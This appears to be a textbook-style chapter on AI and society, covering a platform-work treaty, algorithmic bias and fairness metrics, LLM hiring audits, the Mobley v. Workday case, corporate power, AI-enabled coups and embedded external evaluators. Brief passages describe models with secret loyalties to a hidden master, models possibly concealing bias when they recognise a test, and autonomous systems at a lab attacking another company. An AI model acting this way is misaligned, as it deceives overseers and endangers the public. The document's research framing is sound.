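The annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The ILO is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions set labour standards. The treaty, Convention No. 193, covers pay, safety, social security, algorithmic management and correct employment status, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) notes that it applies to all platform workers whatever their legal status, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs it covers.

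The treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and they still have to enforce it. It could help data workers mainly by making it less attractive for companies to move the work elsewhere. If Kenya alone raises its standards, a labelling company can move to a neighbouring country. The company gains less by moving if the neighbour has accepted the same rules, but a few large countries that stay out could still attract much of the work.

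The convention seems to fit the people who found tasks on Remotasks better than it fits Sama's staff, who had an ordinary employer. The claim against Meta depends instead on how far a client is responsible for what happens to its contractor's workers. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Kenyan courts could hear that claim, although Meta had argued that they had no power over a foreign company.

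## Bias and discrimination

Employers use software to choose workers as well as manage them, and hospitals and banks use similar programs to choose patients and borrowers. People call such a program biased when it treats some groups worse than others, which may mean any of four things.

Statistical bias is consistent error in one direction, as when a kitchen scale adds 50 grams to everything. Error rates can differ between groups without statistical bias. A program that estimates height from photographs may be right on average for both sexes but typically miss by two centimetres for men and eight for women. What counts as unlawful discrimination depends on local law. An American employer may break the law by rejecting someone for being 55, but not for supporting a particular football team. Unfairness is a moral judgement that can apply even to an accurate and legal program, such as one that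 charges a careful driver more for car insurance because her neighbours have many accidents.

The resulting harm can be allocative, such as a lost job, or representational, such as a demeaning stereotype. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* describes both in tests of three Chinese language models. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to underrepresent ethnic minorities in invented cases for medical students. This harm is representational because no one is denied treatment at that point, but the students may later be slower to recognise illness in patients from those minorities. Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication, and a woman would suffer allocative harm if her doctor followed that advice.

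### How bias enters a program

Developers have to choose what a program predicts, and that choice can introduce bias even if the predictions are good. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented the classic case. American hospitals offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex health needs, and many use commercial software to find them. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically picked out patients with risk scores in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

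Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. So a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score, although the software did not use race as an input.

This happened because the software predicted medical costs. Insurers record costs carefully, and sick people usually cost more, so cost seemed a reasonable substitute for need. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Likely reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. The software therefore had a large bias as a measure of health, even though it predicted spending with almost no statistical bias. At the median score, Black patients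 went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

In a simulation, the team replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real program could do as well, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the software was trying to predict. The team's next experiment is a better guide to what a developer could achieve. They trained one program to predict costs and another to predict active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group chosen by the cost program and 26.7% of the group chosen by the illness program. The illness program was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, with its highest-risk group accounting for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost program.

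Unrepresentative data is another source of bias. A program trained on few people from some group mostly learns the patterns of everyone else. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament in African and European countries. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. In two widely used sets of test photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people were lighter-skinned, so a developer could score well without noticing the problem. The companies' training data was secret, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not prove that a shortage of darker-skinned faces had caused the errors. But all three companies soon released versions that made far fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women.

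Developers can also introduce bias by treating people's past decisions as correct answers. If managers used to promote men over equally good women, a program trained on those promotions will learn to do the same. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, suspect something similar at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where software recommended women less often than men. The software's training data may date from a time when recruiters still saw candidates' names and photographs.

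Deleting gender or race from the data often fails to prevent bias because other details can reveal them. A CV that lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, reveals the applicant's probable race and gender. Deletion also makes bias harder to detect. The job portal Jobindex stopped asking people for their gender in 2021, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names to check whether the portal treated women fairly.

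### Three tests of fairness

Suppose a program predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. Let D = 1 if the program flags a person as high-risk and D = 0 if it doesn't. Let Y = 1 if the person goes on to reoffend and Y = 0 if not, and let G be the person's group, a or b. P(D = 1 | G = a) means the share of group a that the program flags. Three common tests of fairness are:

- Equal selection rates: P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b). The program flags the same share of each group.
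- Equal error rates: P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b), and P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = b). It wrongly flags the same share of people who won't reoffend, and misses the same share of those who will.
- Equal predictive value: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b). A flag is equally likely to be right in each group.

These tests gave conflicting results for COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at about the same rate. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in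 Broward County, Florida, and found that both statements were true.

Chouldechova explained this with an equation that links four quantities within a group:

- p, the base rate: the share of the group that reoffends
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flags
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of reoffenders whom it misses
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged people who reoffend

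For a group of N people, the derivation goes like this:

1. Np people reoffend, and the program flags a share 1 − FNR of them. That makes Np(1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. N(1 − p) people do not reoffend, and it flags a share FPR of them. That makes N(1 − p)FPR false flags.
3. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags and false flags are the remaining 1 − PPV, so the number of false flags is (1 − PPV)/PPV times the number of correct ones.
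4. Therefore N(1 − p)FPR = Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
5. Dividing both sides by N(1 − p) gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 70% of the people it flags reoffend (a positive predictive value, or PPV, of 0.7), and it misses 30% of those who reoffend (a false negative rate, or FNR, of 0.3). But half of one group reoffends and only a fifth of the other.

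| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 140 |
| False flags | 150 | 60 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend, and 70% of the people it flags in each of two groups do so. People who would not reoffend can still be four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. If the groups reoffend at different rates and some flags are false, the program can't have both equal predictive value (the share of flagged people who reoffend) and equal error rates. A court could lower the first group's false positive rate to 7.5%, matching the second group's, and keep the predictive value at 70%, but only by missing 82.5% of the first group's reoffenders. In the Broward County data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39%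 for White defendants, so the risk assessment tool COMPAS could not have had both equal predictive value and equal error rates.

The equation doesn't show which test matters more, and it doesn't justify every gap in error rates, because a more accurate program could make fewer mistakes in both groups. The equation also takes the base rates as given. The records show only offences that came to police attention, so if officers arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the 51% is too high and the predictive value is wrong as well. The hospital software shows how misleading it can be to check scores against a flawed measure, since its scores meant almost the same for both races when Obermeyer and colleagues checked them against costs.

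People choose between the tests partly on moral grounds. Someone who thinks officials should treat people alike when the evidence about them is equally strong will favour equal predictive value. Someone who mainly wants to prevent as much crime as possible will often favour it too, because a flag is a poor guide to action if it indicates different levels of risk in different groups. Equal error rates appeal to people who start from the innocent defendant's position, since that person's claim to stay out of jail doesn't depend on how many others in the group reoffend.

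Equal selection rates make most sense to people who think that past injustice caused the difference in base rates, or who value a mixed workforce for its own sake. Chouldechova considers them suitable for jobs and university places, where a law may require them, but hard to justify for predicting crime. In the example, a court that used equal selection rates would have to flag more people from the low-risk group, release more reoffenders from the other group, or both.

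### What audits of language models have found

Buolamwini and Gebru could count mistakes because each photograph had a correct answer. There is rarely a correct answer to whether an applicant deserves an interview, so auditors of hiring programs usually submit the same application under different names and compare the results. Economists have long tested human employers the same way.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of candidates for real American job advertisements. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. The researchers used similar pairs to test for gender bias. The table shows some of the differences, in percentage points.

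| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | White names ahead by 2.12 | Men ahead by 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women ahead by 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black names ahead by 1.04 | Women ahead by 2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Black names ahead by 0.67 | Women ahead by 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them closer to it. They did not test this explanation, and the contrast between generations depends on a single model from 2023. If a program with GPT-3.5-turbo's bias screened a million Black applicants, about 21,200 fewer of them would get an interview than if they had White-sounding names.

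Other audits also found an advantage for women, but it may not extend to pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same CV, but recommended lower pay for her, in some models about 89 cents for each dollar he was offered. An audit of hiring alone would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from an audit of pay alone about whether these models favoured women.

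Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a smaller pay gap in five mostly older models. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. On average, the models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men, or roughly $600 to $1,700 on a salary of $60,000. But the male versions also used phrases such as "technical lead" where the female versions used "people manager", and an employer might pay those roles differently regardless of gender. When the team gave both versions the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

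Details of the test can also change the result. In a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, cited by Keita and colleagues, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts contained realistic details about the employer. The models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. In contrast, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that six freely downloadable models gave women lower scores when the job advertisement stressed traits such as assertiveness, and gave non-White candidates much lower scores when it contained coded exclusionary language. The main cause was an explicit label of the candidate's group, which most real CVs don't have.

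In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 hiring, lending and medical triage requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications differed only in the name. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 comparisons between White applicants and other groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher on average than White applicants, which could be due to chance. The order in which candidates were listed affected their ranking at least as much as race did, with the first candidate gaining about a tenth of a position.

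When the four applications differed only in the names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked later what such a request was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. They may have hidden a preference because they recognised the test, but the ties are weak evidence either way, since the models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings that disguised the test by mixing strong and weak applications. These were precise enough to rule out a penalty in hiring as large as an earlier study had found, but not in lending or triage.

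In lending, Fuster and colleagues found in 2022 that machine learning could predict credit risk more accurately and still widen the differences between racial groups, because some groups gained more than others from the better predictions.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a medical study by Omar and colleagues that found much larger effects. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's social background but none of the clinical facts. Across 1.7 million answers, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. They also sent patients labelled as Black or homeless to urgent care or invasive procedures more often, and recommended advanced scans more often for rich patients. Extra treatment is not always a benefit,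 since an unnecessary operation is dangerous and an unnecessary psychiatric referral can be insulting. Omar and colleagues stated the patients' backgrounds outright, while Vohra and Ravikiran used only names, which may be one reason their triage results differ.

### Whether people would be fairer

A biased program may still discriminate less than the people it replaces. According to Keita and colleagues, more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries have shown widespread racial and ethnic discrimination by employers, with little change over time. In an American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap in a test modelled on that experiment, so on this narrow measure it was fairer than the average large employer. But the test used a researcher's standard question, and an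 employer's software may use different data and instructions.

Kaya and Bogers compared recruiters and software doing the same job at Jobindex, using 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. They divided the share of women in the CV database who were chosen by the share of men, so a ratio of 1 means equal selection rates:

- Recruiters searching on their own: 0.81
- The software's top recommendations: 0.70
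- Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched further: 0.85

Here the people were fairer than the software, and the combination was fairest. But recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often according to the type of job, so the combination's advantage may come from the vacancies it was used for. The ratios also count everyone in the database, qualified or not. If more of the vacancies were in fields dominated by men, a ratio below 1 would not by itself show bias.

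Obermeyer and colleagues found less benefit from human judgement. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the hospital's programme. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of risk scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the most predicted illness in each band. Doctors could see patients' records but corrected very little of the bias. Changing what the software predicted would have helped Black patients more than the doctors' supervision did.

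A developer can also test a program on thousands of matched applications and correct it once, which nobody can do with thousands of managers, though a shared program repeats its mistakes at every employer that uses it. The comparison with people is therefore a good argument for replacing a worse human process with a tested program, but a poor defence of a company that could cheaply remove a bias it knows about. A rejected applicant can fairly ask for the program to be compared with its corrected version instead.

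### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case on hiring software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to thousands of employers. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer had rejected him, sometimes within hours. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports the main allegation, that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff and so may reproduce old biases. Workday denies this.

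The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. She allowed a claim of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. In 2024 she also accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. Applicants can therefore sue the company best placed to fix a fault, as well as the employer.

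In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants over 40 join a collective action on age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. Workday argued that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants against disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On 14 September the plaintiffs asked her to certify wider classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability.

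On 10 November, Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. Workday adds that 112 employers had switched on the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

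A long series of rejections is weak evidence of bias by itself, because most applications fail. The plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. To show bias, the plaintiffs need to know which applicants the software scored and which groups those applicants belonged to. Workday says that the data it handed over contains no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age.

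### Discrimination law for automated decisions

American federal law has no separate rule for discrimination by AI. The ordinary statutes on race, sex, age and disability apply whether an employer uses software or a questionnaire. In a typical disparate impact case, the applicant shows that a practice excludes a protected group at a higher rate. The employer can answer that the practice is necessary for the job, but the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would work as well.

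Regulators have used a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. A hiring program that passes 20% of men and 16% of women just meets this threshold. Because the rule compares selection rates, a program with equal predictive value for both groups can fail it, and the employer then has to justify the difference.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the commission had earlier supported Mobley but had since deleted its guidance on hiring software. The order did not change the statutes, so applicants can still sue. But they have no power to inspect the software before a lawsuit, and it is hard to find a lawyer for a case over one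 lost job.

Some states and cities have added their own rules. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. However, a state audit criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

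EU law bans direct discrimination, such as rejecting a woman because she is a woman. It also bans indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. If an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. This helps people who can't inspect the software an employer uses, but they still need some initial evidence.

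The GDPR also gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made by software alone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score, so a company can't always avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to someone else.

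The AI Act will require developers of hiring and credit programs to check their training data for bias once its delayed duties for high-risk systems apply. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions if they need it to detect and correct bias. Without that permission, privacy rules could prevent a European developer from finding out whether its program discriminates.

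## Corporate power without checks

Derek Mobley could sue the company that sold the hiring software. People affected by an AI company's decisions about which models to build, whom to sell them to or when to withdraw them usually have no legal claim, because the company broke no law. A handful of companies make these decisions for much of the world, and both people who worry about bias and people who worry about extinction object to that.

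### Power, concentration and domination

Power is the ability to affect other people's interests. It is concentrated when a few people or companies hold most of it, and unchecked when its holders don't have to answer to the people they affect or to anyone acting for them. Power can have either property without the other. The only surgeon on an island has concentrated power, but a medical board can revoke her licence. In a city with ten thousand landlords, power is not concentrated, but each landlord has unchecked power over their tenants if the law allows eviction without a reason.

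In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit used the word "domination" for living under unchecked power. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests, even if it never interferes. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The slave may live much as he pleases, but only while the master's mood lasts, so he has to keep the master happy.

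In a milder case, in June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access to its Claude models from Windsurf, a company that makes software for programmers, with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive. News reports had said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. That may be a good business reason. But other customers without a guaranteed notice period could lose access just as quickly, and Pettit raises the question of whether Anthropic has wronged them too, even though it has never cut them off.

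Pettit would say yes, or at least that something is wrong with their position. A supplier might always treat two customers identically, though only one has a contract that guarantees a year's notice. Only the customer without that guarantee needs to stay on good terms with the supplier, even if the supplier never acts.

Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter object that probability explains all of this. If access is worth €1 million a year and there is a 1% chance of losing it arbitrarily, the customer's expected loss is €10,000. On their view, if the chance fell to zero, the customer would have nothing left to complain about. Pettit replies that customers could then make themselves freer by flattering the supplier, which seems wrong. Thomas Simpson objects instead that almost any large group of people could overpower an individual if they combined, so everybody is always dominated. This is a serious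 problem for the theory in general, but it matters less for AI companies, because a company already has a chief executive who can give the order without first organising a crowd.

Exposure to unchecked corporate power harms customers if it has already set them back. For example, a customer might have paid to build a second version of its product on a competitor's model as a precaution, or kept quiet about a fault in Claude for fear of annoying Anthropic. A customer that has done neither, and perhaps has never thought about the matter, has lost nothing yet. In that case, domination is a hazard and arguably a wrong, but calling it a harm stretches the word. Exploitation can likewise be wrong even when the victim gains.

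### Where the companies' power comes from

Frontier models need enormous numbers of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, so even a rich newcomer may have to wait for supplies. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

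Data is easier to get than chips, but the biggest companies have advantages here too. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and it can learn from their conversations where its models fail. Large companies can also afford legal settlements that would bankrupt a start-up. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

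Developers also need investors who can tolerate losses. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) put the company's value at $1 trillion. Shareholders do act as a check, but mostly on whether the company makes money. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reported critics' view that public ownership will test Anthropic's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success.

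Customers become dependent on a supplier because switching costs money. Suppose a hospital pays €1 million a year for a model, and testing a competitor's model to the same standard would cost €600,000. Over three years, the supplier can charge up to €200,000 a year more than an equally good competitor, or 20% of what the hospital pays now, before switching would save the hospital money.

Some of the money goes into politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group of campaign funds with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stricter rules. Voters therefore hear both sides of the argument from groups funded partly by AI companies or their investors.

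The newest source of corporate power is models that companies have not released. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Withholding a dangerous model may be responsible, but the company can still use it for research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. If such models make research much faster, a company could extend its lead over competitors without outsiders noticing.

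### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares in per cent. For four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%:

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, and a merger in such a market is presumed harmful if it raises the index by more than 100. If the two smallest companies in the example merged, their contribution would rise from 500 points to 30² = 900, raising the index by 400.

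The index treats every company as independent. If the company with 40% of the market also controlled the one with 20%, the true figure would be 60² + 30² + 10² = 4,600. With only a minority stake, the figure would be between the index's original value and 4,600, but economists disagree about how to calculate it. This matters in AI because Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic, rent computers to it and compete with it. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025 and sells its own AI products.

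The index also doesn't measure control of inputs. If the four companies all depended on a single chip designer, their market would still score 3,000, although the designer's own market would score 10,000. In cloud computing, Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of the world market in mid-2025 at 30%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. The squares of these shares add up to 1,469. If no other company had more than 4%, the total would be at most about 1,600, which is below the American threshold, even though all three companies own part of a leading developer that rents from them.

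Finally, the index is based on sales, so a model that a company uses only internally has no market share, however capable it is. The people most exposed to a company's power also may not be its customers, as when an employer buys software to reject job applicants.

### The critique of present power

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *Artificial Power*, give the best-known statement of the case against the AI companies as they are now. They wrote it for the AI Now Institute, and it has roughly four premises:

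1. A few companies control the chips, data and money that AI needs.
2. Employers, landlords and governments use AI on people who didn't choose it and can't refuse it.
3. Talk of superhuman AI, of a race with China and of unstoppable progress discourages the public from regulating the companies.
4. Technical fixes to the products leave the companies' power intact, so people have to organise against it.

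The second premise explains why the AI Now Institute thinks the companies have power "that goes far beyond their deep pockets". A company that sells software for managing benefit claims affects how a state treats its poorest citizens, who can't vote the company out or switch to a competitor. The third premise is weaker. According to a summary of the report, the AI Now Institute argues that these narratives obscure structural harms and market concentration. But a narrative can benefit a company and still be true, as when AI companies gained influence by predicting rapid progress that then happened.

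An economist might object that prices are falling and competition is fierce. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Chinese companies also offer strong open-weight models.

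Open weights check one kind of power. Nobody can cut off a customer that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, so Windsurf's problem would not arise. Price competition also protects the customers who pay for the software. Neither does much for a job applicant whom the software rejects, because cheaper software mainly means that more employers can afford it. And the cheap alternative in this case comes from Amazon, one of the largest cloud companies and a shareholder in Anthropic.

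### Seizing power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from a very different worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), that a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. Throughout history, anyone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers, officials and engineers to go along with it, and these people could refuse. If AI can do their jobs, a would-be dictator no longer needs their consent. Davidson and colleagues name three things that would make this more likely:

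- Singular loyalty: the people at the top of a government or company deploy AI systems that obey them alone, where human staff would have had loyalties of their own.
- Secret loyalty: somebody trains a model to serve a hidden master, and it passes this on to the models it helps to build. An army might then buy drones that turn against it.
- Exclusive access: a few people in one company get to use the strongest models for planning, hacking or weapons design before anyone else has anything comparable.

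The argument depends on AI that can replace most of the people a coup requires, including those who use force, and robots are still well short of that. It also depends on one group being so far ahead that others can't resist with models of their own. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best public ones, which is reassuring if progress is steady. But if a company's internal models are speeding up its research, a lead of a few months could matter as much as a lead of several years does now. A model might also refuse to take part, but the people who train it can try to remove the refusal.

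The remedies in these two bodies of work can conflict. Suppose each AI company has a 1% chance of containing someone who would attempt a takeover. With ten independent companies, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. With one company the chance stays at 1%, but no competitor could stop an attempt. Breaking up the industry, which appeals to many critics of corporate power, therefore makes an attempt more likely but also easier to defeat. Giving governments control of the strongest models is also risky because heads of government have carried out coups. Davidson and colleagues mostly recommend checks that don't change the industry's structure, such as rules against helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the best models so that nobody has exclusive use of them.

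Both groups would still want outsiders to know what goes on inside the companies, and 2026 brought the first serious attempt at that.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside experts used to test models shortly before release, on the developer's terms. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Such tests also come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. During the summer, autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this.

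In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe narrower arrangements at OpenAI. METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, are also due to work at OpenAI.

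| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Agreed areas only | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What the company can remove | Material in categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, though not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
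| Further limits on publishing | Anthropic decides what falls into the categories | Nothing based on talks with staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Can it describe the effect of the limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The categories at Anthropic include customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of its models, according to Sizov (2026), who covered the agreement for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. They mattered in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to withhold information that could help other developers go faster.

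That reason is hard to dismiss, because anyone who fears a race to build more powerful AI should not want every competitor to read the methods. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive counted. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know roughly what they are taking on trust.

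METR has also shown that it will disagree with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's arrangement drew more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects the access to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Transluce says its own access is not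 "employee-like". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily, but concluded that Altman still had not kept his promise. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, since it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

A more basic complaint is that the companies can dismiss the assessors. A month before the work at Anthropic was announced, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and close social ties to AI companies, some of whose employees work in the same building. METR had already disclosed those ties, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for its assessments, although companies supply the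 access and computing.

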